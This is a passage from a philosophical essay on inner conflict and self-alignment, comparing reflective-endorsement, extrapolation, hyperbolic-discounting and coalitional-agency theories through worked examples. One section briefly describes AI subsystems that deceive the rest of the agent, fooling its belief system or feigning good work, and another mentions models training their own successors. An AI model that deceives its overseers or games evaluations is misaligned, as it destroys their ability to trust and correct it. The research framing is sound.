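A policy for the AI is admissible only if J ≤ ε, where ε is a tolerance that somebody has to choose.

Kanwal and Tran suggest several ways to define the disagreement. If each layer gives a probability for each action, or has utilities on suitable scales, one can compare those numbers. If only the rankings are trustworthy, one can use Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders. Kendall's tau suits the evening with the phone because the parts' utilities have no common scale. The entries below show which option each ranking places higher.

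| Pair | Endorsed ranking | Career part | Comfort part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or work | Rest | Work | Rest |
| Rest or scroll | Rest | Rest | Rest |
| Work or scroll | Work | Work | Scroll |

The endorsed ranking differs from the career part's ranking on one of the three pairs of options, and from the comfort part's ranking on another. The two parts' rankings differ from each other on both of those pairs. The endorsed ranking is the only one exactly halfway between them, so this person's reflection looks like an even compromise.

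Kanwal and Tran don't say how to combine the distances when there are more than two layers. If we treat the three rankings as layers and average the distances, D = (1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 4/9, or about 0.44. Seven such evenings with γ = 0.9 give J ≈ 2.32, which exceeds a tolerance of 2.

Suppose an assistant breaks the application into small, painless steps, and from the fourth evening the comfort part ranks work above scrolling. Its ranking then matches the endorsed layer's, D falls to 2/9, J for the week is about 1.76, and the assistant's policy is admissible.

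Even an assistant that did nothing would have failed the test in this example, because J includes conflict the person already had. Kanwal and Tran describe the tolerance as a limit on the disagreement a system may *induce*, so it would make sense to subtract any disagreement that would have existed without the system. The number also depends on which options we list. If we add cleaning the oven, which all three rankings put last, there are six pairs instead of three and D halves to 2/9, even though nobody's conflict is any milder.

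More seriously, D depends on what the layers prefer, not on what the person does. If the person learned to rest every evening while both layers kept their rankings, D would still be 4/9. D measures how much the layers disagree, but Frankfurt and Watson describe a gap between what a person endorses and what moves them to act.

Kanwal and Tran's second constraint, reflective endorsement, comes closer to capturing that gap, because it depends on whether the person later approves of what they did. Someone who ranks rest first at midnight, after four hours of scrolling, plainly doesn't approve of the scrolling.

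Replacing what a person cares about can remove the conflict and still satisfy both constraints. A video feed could be so absorbing that after a month all three of a person's rankings become scroll, rest, work. The layers would then agree completely, so D would be 0, and the person would look back on the month with approval.

Kanwal and Tran try to block this with a third constraint, which limits how far a person's preferences may stray from where they would have gone under some baseline policy. The feed reversed six of the nine pairwise preferences in the table and the helpful assistant reversed one, so a cap of two reversals would allow the assistant and stop the feed. But they admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person is already on a harmful course, and they give addiction as one example. Frankfurt's unwilling addict needs a large change in first-order desires.

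### When the unendorsed motive is the better one

This view assumes that when an agent's motives conflict with what it endorses, what it endorses has the better claim to be its values. Arpaly's main counterexample is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man who has escaped from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of his slave-owning society and believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting for runaways give him the chance, he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he has been weak and wicked.

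By Frankfurt's test or Watson's, Huck seems to have failed to act on his own values. Arpaly thinks he acted well and deserves credit for it. In her reading, the weeks on the raft have led Huck to see Jim as a person like himself, and this moves him. He is responding to a good moral reason, although his conscience is mistaken and he has no theory that would let him recognise the reason as a moral one.

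One reply is that the view is only an account of what Huck's values are, and a person's values can be bad. On this reply, Huck did value property rights over Jim's freedom, so he was misaligned with himself, and it was good that he was. The reply is consistent, but it makes self-alignment less attractive as a goal. It also seems wrong about Huck, who cares more about Jim than about the rules he can recite.

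The more popular reply is that Huck hadn't reflected properly. He took his principles from the adults around him and never asked whether they were true. If he had thought it through, with a clear view of what slavery was and who Jim was, he would have endorsed what he did. This is plausible, but it changes the theory so that Huck's values are the ones he *would* endorse under better conditions. Defenders of the theory then have to say which conditions those are and how to find out what he would think in them.

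### The charge of inventing an inner rational agent

Behavioural economics found that people's choices depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as where a cafeteria displays the cake. Many economists responded by treating these choices as distorted signals of true preferences, which they took to be the ones a person would act on with full information, unlimited powers of thought and complete self-control. Policy could then aim to satisfy those preferences.

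Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this programme in 2016 for modelling a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell that interferes with what the agent wants. Psychology provides no evidence for such an agent, and it is unclear whether removing errors would leave a consistent set of preferences. For example, a customer might want the cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when the fruit is there. Even with perfect attention, memory and logic, the customer would not have to find the cake equally tempting in both positions. The customer may have no settled preference and be making no mistake.

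The same goes for the evening with the phone. With complete self-control, the person would do whatever they decided, but self-control wouldn't help them decide whether to rest or work.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that nobody needs to believe in a little agent inside. A claim about what someone would prefer if they weren't confused or distracted is an ordinary counterfactual, like a claim about what they would order if they could read the menu. That seems right for simple mistakes. If someone rests because they have the wrong date for a deadline, we can be fairly sure what they would do if they knew the right one. The reply is weaker when the correction leaves several answers open, as it often does in conflicts between career and comfort.

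The ranking that the person with the phone stated when they stopped to think is some evidence that they already endorsed it, but asking can also create the answer. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people's preferences changed with the wording of the question, or with whether they had to choose between options, rate them or price them. A stated ranking is better evidence if the person gives it again on other days and in answer to differently worded questions, and better still if they will pay to bind themselves to it in advance.

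### Extrapolating what people would want

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, where their wishes would then agree. He gives the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

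Fred's case is easy because he wants only one thing. Yudkowsky used the term *muddle* for harder cases, in which a person would want an apple if they got a banana and a banana if they got an apple. Someone who wants to work whenever they are resting, and to rest whenever they are working, is muddled in this sense. His proposal counts people's extrapolated wishes as coherent only where they agree strongly and aren't muddled, so the AI would have no coherent wish to act on in many inner conflicts.

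Kulveit and Hadshar thought this proposal was aimed at the right problem, but objected that it reads as a list of desirable features and that nobody has said what it means as a training objective or in code. They liked the idea of putting people in a box to deliberate for thousands of years in principle, but thought an AI that could run such a process reliably would already have to be well aligned.

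They also considered a more modest approach: taking account of a person's meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have or act on. They thought naive versions of this just move the conflict up a level, because preferences and meta-preferences can settle together in many different ways.

Suppose the person asks themselves that evening how seriously to take tiredness. If they start from ambition, they may conclude that tiredness is an excuse and put work first. If they start from a wish for a calm life, they may conclude that tiredness is a warning and put rest first. Either way, the person they become will approve of the reasoning that led there. Such an outcome is what mathematicians call a fixed point, a point that a process maps to itself. Kulveit and Hadshar suspected that humans have many, perhaps infinitely many.

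Charlie Steiner, replying under the post, accepted all of this but didn't see it as an objection. He argued that there are many ways to model a person as having preferences, so there are many stable outcomes, and plenty of them are good. If a process supposedly has only one, something in it must be biasing the result. He thought we should stop looking for the one correct outcome and build a reasoning process that is trustworthy by our own standards.

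Kulveit answered that he worried mainly that people who don't understand the process they have set up will end up somewhere bad, and less about the number of fixed points. He would expect reasonable results from humans deliberating in a box for thousands of years, because we more or less understand how that works. But he would not trust a series of ever more powerful language models that deliberated for just as long and decided how to train their own successors. Steiner replied that this was fair enough.

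In another comment, Micah Carroll thought that aligning an AI with people's meta-preferences might mostly work before it ran into the same conceptual limits as preferences. He still considered it more practical than a long period of reflection or a safe implementation of Yudkowsky's proposal.

Kulveit and Steiner disagree less than they first appear to, since both would accept several good outcomes and neither would trust a process that nobody understands. Steiner's standard is still hard to apply to a divided person. The ambitious version of the person with the phone will trust a process that discounts tiredness, but the relaxed version will not. If "our own standards" means the person's current standards, before any extrapolation, they include the standards of both versions.

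## The view that an agent is made of parts with values of their own

If the ambitious and relaxed versions of a person would trust different ways of reflecting, perhaps neither is the real one. On the view that an agent is made of parts, a person has several sources of motivation, each with its own aims, and none has the authority to settle what the person values. Conflict between the parts is normal, but a person is self-unaligned when the parts settle it badly and get less than they could have had. The evening with the phone is a clear case, because both parts would have preferred rest.

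Defenders of this view disagree about what the parts are. In the version with the most experimental support, the parts are the same person at different times of day.

### Bargaining with one's future selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (2012), starts from the way people and animals value delayed rewards. He uses the formula

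V = V₀ / (1 + kD)

where V₀ is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay and k is the person's degree of impatience. The curve is a hyperbola, so value falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and slowly after that.

Take the evening again, but leave out the grant application. Suppose scrolling gives a reward of 3 at eight in the evening. Resting gives a reward of 8, but only at eight the next morning, when the person wakes up refreshed. (Discounting multiplies these amounts, so unlike the parts' utilities they need a true zero, which is no reward at all.) If k is 0.25 per hour, the two rewards have these values through the day:

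| Time of choice | Scrolling | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 am | 3 / (1 + 0.25 × 12) = 0.75 | 8 / (1 + 0.25 × 24) = 1.14 |
| 4:48 pm | 3 / (1 + 0.25 × 3.2) = 1.67 | 8 / (1 + 0.25 × 15.2) = 1.67 |
| 8:00 pm | 3 | 8 / (1 + 0.25 × 12) = 2 |

At breakfast the person prefers to rest that evening. From about 4:50 p.m. they prefer to scroll, although they have learned nothing new about either option. Economists traditionally assume exponential discounting, V = V₀ × δᴰ, which rules out this reversal. However far off the evening is, the person compares 3 for scrolling with 8δ¹² for rest. They prefer rest all day if δ is 0.95 per hour, and scrolling all day if it is 0.9.

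Experimenters have found such reversals in pigeons as well as people, so culture and hints from the experimenter can't be the whole explanation. Pigeons will also peck a key whose only effect is to stop them from choosing a small, immediate portion of food later. Similarly, people buy tempting foods in small packets when large ones are better value.

This doesn't show that the curve is a hyperbola. Many economists prefer David Laibson's model, which discounts exponentially but also reduces the value of everything that isn't imminent by a fixed proportion. *It will be worth it, in the end* (2026) shows that both models predict the same kind of reversal. Ainslie's best evidence against Laibson's model is that people reverse even when neither reward is close. People who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years often didn't prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. Laibson's model predicts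 no reversal here because none of these payments is imminent, so the extra reduction is the same proportion for all of them.

The breakfast self and the evening self are now in conflict, but both care how the person's life goes, so Ainslie calls their relationship limited warfare. Tonight's self wants to scroll tonight and have all the later selves rest. Each later self will want the same exception when its turn comes.

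A personal rule, such as "I rest on weeknights", can lead a person to choose rest over scrolling by making tonight's choice stand for a whole series. At eight in the evening, scrolling beats rest by 3 to 2 if the person considers only tonight. If they expect to make the same choice every evening, they should add the discounted rewards from the later evenings. Rest then beats scrolling by 3.95 to 3.94 over five evenings, and by 4.38 to 4.12 over seven. Under exponential discounting, adding the later evenings would not change which option is better, because the two rewards are in the same ratio every night.

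It is hard to make tonight count as part of the series, because tomorrow's self can't punish tonight's for scrolling. But scrolling tonight is evidence that the person will scroll on other nights too, so they become less confident of getting the future they were counting on. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would gain by cheating in any one round but holds back to keep the other's cooperation. In *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction* (2013), he describes each choice as a test case for later ones. People usually cheat by finding a reason why tonight is special. If the reason is good enough, they can take the evening off without losing faith in the rule, but people judge their own reasons too generously.

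A lapse can therefore do disproportionate damage. When experimenters gave alcoholic volunteers either alcohol or an indistinguishable placebo, believing they had drunk alcohol made the volunteers feel craving, but the alcohol itself did not. Ainslie describes an addict who has broken every rule they can think of as bankrupt, because they can no longer believe any promise they make to themselves. He interprets the advice to stay sober one day at a time as a way to start bargaining with oneself again when there is very little trust.

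The evidence for this bargaining is weaker than for the reversals. In some experiments, people chose the larger, later reward more often after the experimenter pointed out that their current choice might predict their future ones. The effect was smaller than when the first choice committed them for the whole series. Feedback between choices and expectations is also hard to isolate in a laboratory.

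Ainslie's *Précis of Breakdown of Will* (2005) presents a model with no governing faculty, unlike theories in which one, such as the ego, evaluates future choices consistently. In his model, the long-term interest wins only when it can make a credible deal.

This explains why a plan made at breakfast fails at eight, but not why the person with the phone rests when the funder's website goes down. In the calculation above, taking the application away at eight would leave scrolling at 3 and rest at 2, so they would still scroll. Their evening also seems to involve a conflict between things they want at the same time.

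### Subsystems that work at cross purposes

In 1986 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of small agents, each too simple to have a mind of its own. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who work on the theory of agents, use the term *subsystem alignment* for the problem of building one agent out of parts that don't work against each other. This is part of their research on embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about.

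In their simplest example, an agent has one subsystem that wants accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well the agent is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may find that the easiest way to do well is to fool the first. They call a design robust to relative scale if it avoids such failures even when some parts are much stronger than others. They admit that treating the two subsystems as separate agents isn't very realistic, but think the problem is hard to avoid in real systems too.

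An agent might end up with conflicting parts because it has to break big tasks into smaller ones. An agent that builds houses may need a subsystem for stairs, which should care about stairs only as parts of houses. The subsystem can't hold the whole plan for the house, or it would be as complicated as the full agent. But if it pursues something simpler, it may learn to convince the rest of the agent that the stairs are fine instead of building good ones. People do something similar when they spend an evening choosing fonts for a grant application, which feels like work and eases their guilt.

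Conflicting parts can also come from search. If a designer finds a solution by trying huge numbers of programs, the program selected may pursue a goal of its own. That goal only has to serve the designer's purpose in the cases the search covered. A search for a good pizza maker might find something that enjoys kneading dough. Demski and Garrabrant's larger example is evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced animals that want many other things.

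They recommend aiming for a unified system, so they treat a part with a separate goal as a defect. That makes sense for a house-building machine, which had a purpose before it had parts, but it is less clear that a person did. Nobody designed the comfort part to serve a larger plan, and its values have as good a claim to shape the plan as the career part's do.

### Parts and wholes as the same kind of thing

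Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a post edited from a conversation with the language model Claude, treats agents made of agents as common and often healthy. Kulveit argues that AI alignment research lacks a mathematical theory of such agents, and sets out what the theory would have to do.

A theory of such agents must treat the parts and the whole as the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails this test, because a contract isn't an agent and can't be a member of something larger. The theory must also be able to describe conflict between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. It should allow different levels to have different beliefs and to have goals about one another. For example, a company may want its employees to be more loyal.

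The toy model that Kulveit and Hadshar published a year earlier doesn't meet this standard. Its aggregation procedure isn't an agent, and its parts share a world model, so the career part and the comfort part can't disagree about how tired the person is.

Kulveit decides what counts as an agent using a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use the laws of physics, assume that it will work as designed, or attribute beliefs and desires to it. If the last method is useful, we can treat the thing as an agent. Companies pass this test, but a crowd in a shopping centre probably doesn't, because we can predict its behaviour better by thinking about the individual people and how crowds move. An agent made of parts needn't be more powerful than those parts. Kulveit's example is a university's tea appreciation society, which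 has some agency but less than its members.

One reader of the post tried to make the test precise. Roughly, a choice shows intent if it is the single best choice for some set of beliefs and goals. Suppose two players can each show heads, show tails or flip a coin, and both flip. Each may have a good reason, such as keeping the other from guessing the result. But no goal the pair could have about how the coins land makes double flipping their single best plan, because showing some fixed pair of faces would do at least as well. So each player counts as an agent, but the pair doesn't. If both show heads, the pair can count as an agent too.

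Kulveit hopes that a good theory could eventually express what it means for a whole to be *kind* to its parts. Some people suppress or try to delete the parts they find troublesome, which can end in an internal dictatorship, whereas he wants his own desires to "trust the whole". A person who forces themselves to work through exhaustion may behave the same way tonight as one who works after promising themselves rest tomorrow. But if the second person keeps the promise, the part that wants comfort has less reason to resist next time.

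Ainslie similarly distinguishes suppressing an impulse, which takes effort, from resolve, which he thinks need not. Massin and Gauchot, in *Resolve is always effortful* (2021), accept the distinction but deny that resolve can be effortless. They think the supposed examples are habits formed by earlier acts of resolve. If they are right, a person who wins the trust of their parts still has to make an effort at first.

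### Dividing the cake

Kulveit left the mathematics for later. In 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposed a more detailed account called *coalitional agency*. He began by asking what a group of ideal decision makers would become if they merged.

Each member of the group picks the option with the highest expected utility. On the standard view, the merged agent should pick the option with the highest expected weighted sum of the members' utilities. Ngo objects with an example in which two agents, Alice and Bob, each get one unit of utility for every cake they eat, no matter how many they have already eaten.

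Suppose there are ten cakes and Alice gets *a* of them. With weights w_A and w_B, the merged agent maximises

w_A × a + w_B × (10 − a) = 10w_B + (w_A − w_B) × a

This is linear in *a*, so if Alice's weight is larger, the best value of *a* is 10 and she gets every cake. If Bob's is larger, he gets them all. With equal weights, every division scores the same, so the merged agent is indifferent among them, and a tiny incentive could lead it to give everything to one person. No choice of weights makes it prefer five cakes each.

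They could toss a coin for the cakes. But an agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results, so if they jointly prefer the toss, they aren't acting as such an agent. The loser would also have a strong reason to back out.

A commenter correctly replied that the example depends on Alice and Bob never tiring of cake. If each person's utility were the square root of the number of cakes they got, equal weights would favour five each, for a total utility of 4.47, against 3.16 if one person got all ten. The commenter added that a real Alice who valued every cake equally would be happy to let all the cakes go to whoever was cheaper to supply. If each had an even chance of being the cheaper one, she would get more cake on average.

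Ngo agreed but thought such a deal would not last outside ideal conditions. Alice and Bob would have a reason to lie about how much it took to supply them, and either would want to leave on learning that they would get no more cake. This seems to me the stronger part of his case.

The parts also have a reason to lie about what they want. If the merged agent adds up whatever utilities the parts report, the career part gains by exaggerating, since doubling its numbers is enough to make the agent spend the evening working instead of resting. An outside observer who knew the true utilities could ignore the exaggeration, but inside a group, the only way to learn what a member wants may be to ask it.

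Ngo therefore looks for procedures that are *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each part does best by following them honestly. A familiar one for sharing a cake is for one person to cut and the other to choose. For an agent that has to form beliefs, make plans and evaluate results, he suggests a different mechanism for each job:

- **Prediction markets for beliefs.** The parts trade claims that pay out if something happens, such as "I will finish by Friday if I rest tonight". The price serves as the whole agent's belief, and a part that keeps getting things wrong loses its stake.
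- **Auctions for plans.** A part bids for the right to carry out its plan, and if it wins, it collects whatever reward the plan brings. Exaggerating the plan's value would mean paying more than it gets back. Ngo prefers auctions here because a plan needs one part to coordinate all the steps.
- **Votes for values.** Events can't prove a part's values right or wrong, so a market has nothing to pay out on. Ngo favours a random ballot, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote.

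If each part has half the votes and votes for its favourite, a random ballot gives the person an even chance of working or resting. The career part then averages 7 and the comfort part 4, more than the 1 and 3 they get from scrolling. Ngo also expects parts to trade votes and reach compromises, but he notes that they may start with extreme demands to win bigger concessions.

Kulveit complained that a contract between parts isn't obviously an agent, and the same could be said of any procedure for combining them. Ngo's answer is that the market's prices can count as the whole agent's beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals. He conjectures, without proof, that ideal bargainers would often arrive at something like this arrangement, but he calls the work vague and tentative.

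### A bargain over two evenings

On this view, the person scrolls because each part is holding out for the activity it likes best. The comfort part refuses to work because it prefers scrolling. The career part's refusal to rest looks foolish on a single evening, because it would gain by letting the person rest. It makes more sense if the career part is refusing to concede every future evening as well. When the website is down, the career part can't get an evening of work, so it lets the person rest.

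Suppose the deadline leaves two evenings, and each part values the pair at the sum of its values for the two.

| Two evenings | Career part | Comfort part |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll, scroll | 2 | 6 |
| Work, rest | 14 | 8 |
| Rest, rest | 8 | 16 |
| Work, work | 20 | 0 |

Working one evening and resting the other is better for both parts than scrolling on both evenings. We can see this without comparing the career part's numbers with the comfort part's. Resting on both evenings would also be better for both parts than scrolling, so they still have something to bargain over, but alternating gives each its favourite once.

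The order matters. If the person works first, both parts prefer rest to scrolling on the second evening, and neither gains by returning to the stalemate. If they rest first, the comfort part has already had its rest by the second evening and would rather scroll than work.

Even if work comes first, the comfort part has to care enough about tomorrow. If it gives tomorrow evening a weight of w, it gets 8w from the bargain and 3 + 3w from scrolling twice, so it should accept only if w is above 0.6. With the discount rate from the earlier calculation, a reward 24 hours away has a weight of 1/7, so the bargain would fail. A smaller one might work. If the person worked for an hour and then rested for an hour, the reward would be an hour away, with a weight of 0.8.

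It also isn't obvious what would make the parts keep an agreement. Ngo raised this problem in an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, about agents whose goals bargain with one another as they develop. A later self may face strong pressure to break a commitment, especially if the earlier self made it by mistake. He tentatively answers that a person who breaks their past selves' promises can hardly expect their future selves to keep the ones they make now. This is close to Ainslie's idea of a test case, but it offers little help to someone who has broken their last ten promises to rest tomorrow.

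### Whether the parts explain anything

The traditional objection to inner agents is that they are homunculi, little people in the head. If we say that someone wants to rest because a part of them wants to rest, we still have to explain why that part wants to rest. A commenter on Kulveit's post argued that a group of agents is a poor model of a single human mind, and that the idea is much more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter thought that we can describe a mind that way, but that the description isn't very useful.

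One answer is that the parts can be simpler than the person. Ngo thinks that if we keep dividing an agent, we eventually reach parts that barely plan. A part for picking up a cup might operate for one second, with a utility of 1 for picking it up, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over. It is easy to see how something could have goals that simple, so the regress stops. But a part that simple can't negotiate over grant applications. *Coalitional agency* assumes that parts understand their situation and protect their own interests, and Ngo concedes that this becomes less plausible the further we divide the agent.

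The better answer is to show that the bargaining theory makes predictions. In the evening with the phone, it predicts that losing access to the application will make the person rest. A theory with one ordering can match this by treating guilty rest and guilt-free rest as different options. The bargaining theory also predicts that a promise to work tomorrow will relieve tonight's guilt if the person usually keeps such promises, but not if they usually break them. Someone could adjust the single ordering to fit that too, but the ordering itself gives no particular reason to expect this result.

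This objection applies less to Ainslie's theory, because he treats competing interests as one person's preferences at different times and doesn't assume that parts of the brain have incompatible goals. But in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, a chapter of *Breakdown of Will* that appeared online in 2012, he admits that we experience ourselves as basically unitary. He also finds it surprising that people have so rarely noticed the bargaining between these interests if it is central to how they form intentions.

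Another argument for parts comes from options that an agent doesn't rank. The AI researcher John Wentworth pointed out that we can model such an agent as a committee whose members each have a veto. If the career part vetoes any switch from work to rest, and the comfort part vetoes any switch from rest to work, the person will keep doing whichever they are already doing.

But people can leave options unranked for other reasons, such as indifference, lack of information, or not having thought for long enough. One reader defended the committee model as describing only how the agent behaves, not what is inside it. That use is reasonable, but it doesn't let us infer that the agent has parts, or that it would benefit from helping them bargain.

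We can test for some of these alternatives. If offering the person a euro to choose either option doesn't sway them, they aren't indifferent. If they are still stuck after a good night's sleep and with all the facts, limited thought becomes a less likely explanation and conflicting parts a more likely one.

Giving every part a say also raises a moral worry. Watson's squash player places no value on his urge to hit his opponent, but if that urge counts as a part, it seems to deserve a vote. A defender could say that a passing urge is too small to belong to the coalition, or that the other parts will outvote it. But an addict's craving is lasting and strong. If its influence comes from bargaining power, the settlement may give it far more than the person thinks it deserves, and it is hard to explain what is wrong with that without again giving some layer special authority.

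### Whether a coalition would last

Even a fair coalition might not last, because the parts could pick a leader at random and let it run everything, which would turn the agent back into an ordinary maximiser with one set of goals. Ngo replied that choosing a random leader is very far from Pareto-optimal, so the parts could find something better for all of them. He accepted that coalitions can fall into dictatorship, as countries do, but argued that dictatorships tend to lose out to countries that avoid it. Another commenter doubted that this would last, noting that democracies have been dominant only since about the eighteenth century and may lose their advantage once AI can do most human work.

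Ngo's first point doesn't hold for the evening with the phone. If a coin toss decides which part is in charge each evening, the career part gets an average of 7 per evening and the comfort part 4. Over two evenings that comes to 14 and 8, the same as they get by alternating. So when the only options are work, rest and scrolling, choosing the leader at random leaves neither part worse off on average.

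His point does hold if there is a compromise that both parts prefer to the toss. An hour of work might relieve most of the guilt and make the time off afterwards more restful. If that evening were worth 8 to the career part and 6 to the comfort part, both would do better by agreeing to it than by tossing for control.

A permanent leader also has to deal with the part that lost. If the career part wins the toss and leads permanently, the comfort part gets 0 every evening, but it can still get 3 by making the person too tired to open the application. The career part would stay in charge only as long as it could suppress the tiredness.

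## Defining and calculating conflict between parts

A career part that has to suppress tiredness every evening is in conflict with the comfort part, but it is hard to say how much. Measuring how far the person fell short of what they ought to have done requires us to decide which part was right. Other measures don't require that judgment, but they don't all measure the same thing, and some depend on how we divide the person into parts.

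### What both parts lose

The Pareto frontier is the set of Pareto-optimal options. A person's shortfall from it is how much each part would gain if the person moved to it. On the evening with the phone, switching from scrolling to rest would gain 3 for the career part and 5 for the comfort part.

Changing the scale of a part's numbers can change which option has the highest total, but scrolling still scores lower than rest for both parts. If we multiply the career part's numbers by five, work has the highest total, with 50 against 28 for rest and 8 for scrolling. Rest still beats scrolling by 20 to 5 for the career part and by 8 to 3 for the other part.

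If we multiply the career part's numbers by any positive weight w, rest scores 4w + 8 and scrolling scores w + 3, so scrolling never scores highest. Work scores higher than rest when w is above 4/3.

Combining the two gains into one figure requires an assumption about how the parts' values compare, which we were trying to avoid. One method is to rescale each part's values so that its worst option is 0 and its best is 1. Moving to rest then gains 1/3 of the career part's range and 5/8 of the comfort part's, and we could call the smaller gain, 1/3, the shortfall. Multiplying a part's numbers no longer changes the result, but we have assumed that a third of one part's range matters as much as a third of the other's. The ranges also depend on which options we list. If the person could also delete the application, and the career part valued that at −8, its range would double and the shortfall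 would fall to 1/6, even though the person was never going to choose that option.

The Pareto frontier can also change if lotteries between options are allowed. Suppose working with the television on is worth 6 to the career part and 5 to the comfort part. Neither work nor rest is better for both parts, so working with the television on is Pareto-optimal. But a lottery with a 65% chance of rest and a 35% chance of work is worth 6.1 and 5.2 on average. If the person is willing to choose at random, working with the television on is no longer Pareto-optimal.

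The shortfall measures waste rather than conflict. It is zero for a person whose career part always gets its way. Someone whose parts agreed about everything would still have a shortfall if habit kept that person on the phone.

### How far the parts' goals clash

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, score opposition instead of waste, although they do it for groups of people and AI systems. They divide life into problem areas. In each area an agent has at most one goal, and a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it cares. Any two goals have a probability c of being incompatible. The misalignment in an area is the average, over all pairs of agents, of

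c × √(w₁ × w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the two agents' weights. Their example has a shopper, a shop and the shop's recommender system. When the shopper buys groceries, c is 0.1 for every pair and the score is 0.09. When the shopper is trying not to buy household goods on impulse, c is 0.9 between the shopper and the recommender, and the score for all three is 0.42. The same agents can be well aligned in one area and badly aligned in another.

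We can put the career part and the comfort part into this formula as if they were separate agents. If we set c to 1, because nobody can work and rest at the same time, and the weights to 0.9 and 0.6, the score is √0.54, or about 0.73. This is a sensible measure of how opposed the parts are, and it doesn't determine which part should win. But the score would be the same whether the person worked, rested or scrolled, because the formula includes goals but not outcomes. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover whether an agent's actions turn out well or badly for it.

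The score also depends on how many parts we count. Two fully opposed parts with maximum weights score 1. If we describe the career part as three parts with the same goal, only three of the six pairs clash and the score drops to 0.5, even though the person hasn't changed.

The formula compares pairs of agents, so it gives no value for an undivided person. It also sets the conflict between a goal and itself to zero, so alignment in this model is reflexive by definition, and an agent is always aligned with an exact copy of itself.

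Kierans and colleagues discuss inner conflict in an appendix. Someone may want a cookie for its taste but not want it because of its sugar, which breaks the rule of one goal per area. They propose splitting "eating a cookie" into "consuming sugar" and "having the experience of eating a cookie", so that the person has one goal in each. They suspect that such a split is always possible and suggest combining the results by weight to reach a final judgement, but they leave testing both ideas to future work.

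For the evening with the phone, the areas would be progress on the application and recovery from the day. The person wants more of each, so there is no conflict within either area and the score is zero. But the person still has only one evening to divide between them. The weights on the areas now settle that conflict, and a larger weight on progress makes the career part win. The measure can be applied to parts if we treat them as agents, but the proposed repair removes the conflict we wanted to measure.

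### A committee that must agree

Both of these calculations take the parts as given. Wentworth instead derives his committee, whose members each have a veto, from an agent's preferences. His example in *Why Subagents?* (2019) is an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and prefers a pizza with both toppings to any of these. When offered a trade between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it has.

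Wentworth calls preferences consistent if they never go in a circle. The pizza agent's preferences are consistent but incomplete. A committee with one member who wants pepperoni and another who wants mushroom would make the same choices as the agent. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences.

The *order dimension* of an agent's preferences is the smallest number of members needed to represent them. Each member has a complete ranking of the options, and the agent prefers one option to another exactly when every member ranks the first above the second.

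In the evening with the phone, both parts rank rest above scrolling, but they disagree about how work compares with either. One ranking can't reproduce this, because it would have to place work above or below each of the others. Two rankings can, so the order dimension is 2. The only pair that works is the career part's ranking (work, rest, scrolling) and the comfort part's (rest, scrolling, work), so here we could recover both rankings from the committee's decisions.

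But two is only the minimum number of members. Suppose we add a third with the person's endorsed ranking of rest, work, scrolling. It agrees with the other two that rest beats scrolling, and those two already disagree about everything else, so the committee's decisions stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the decisions whether the committee includes the endorsed ranking.

Order dimension is also a poor measure of how serious a conflict is. Two parts that rank a hundred activities in exactly opposite orders disagree about every change, but the order dimension is still only 2.

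The committee is more useful for finding where the evening goes wrong. A committee that was scrolling would switch to rest as soon as somebody suggested it, because both members prefer rest. The person's parts have the same preferences, yet the person doesn't switch. The fault must therefore lie in the aggregation procedure, which lets the career part block rest even when the alternative is scrolling, which the career part likes less.

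One reader of Wentworth's post said something similar about people in general, that groups of parts seem to fight for control. Another replied that unanimity is a fair approximation if we count only the parts strong enough to block a particular decision. That doesn't resolve this person's case, because both of the blocking parts would vote for rest.

Wentworth includes agents whose choices depend on how they reached their current state by splitting that state according to the route taken. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Treating New York as two states, one for each route, makes these preferences consistent. We could similarly split rest into rest with the funder's website working and rest with it down. This is the same redescription that let a single ordering fit the person's choices, and it has the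 same weakness.

### Contracts between the parts

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind about whether such a committee would last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the committee's members can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. In their example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| Topping | David | John |
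|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get three random offers to swap their pizza for another, and either can refuse. John refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to swap anchovy for pepperoni, yet both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom. So they sign a contract in which John accepts the first swap and David accepts the second. Together they now have a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

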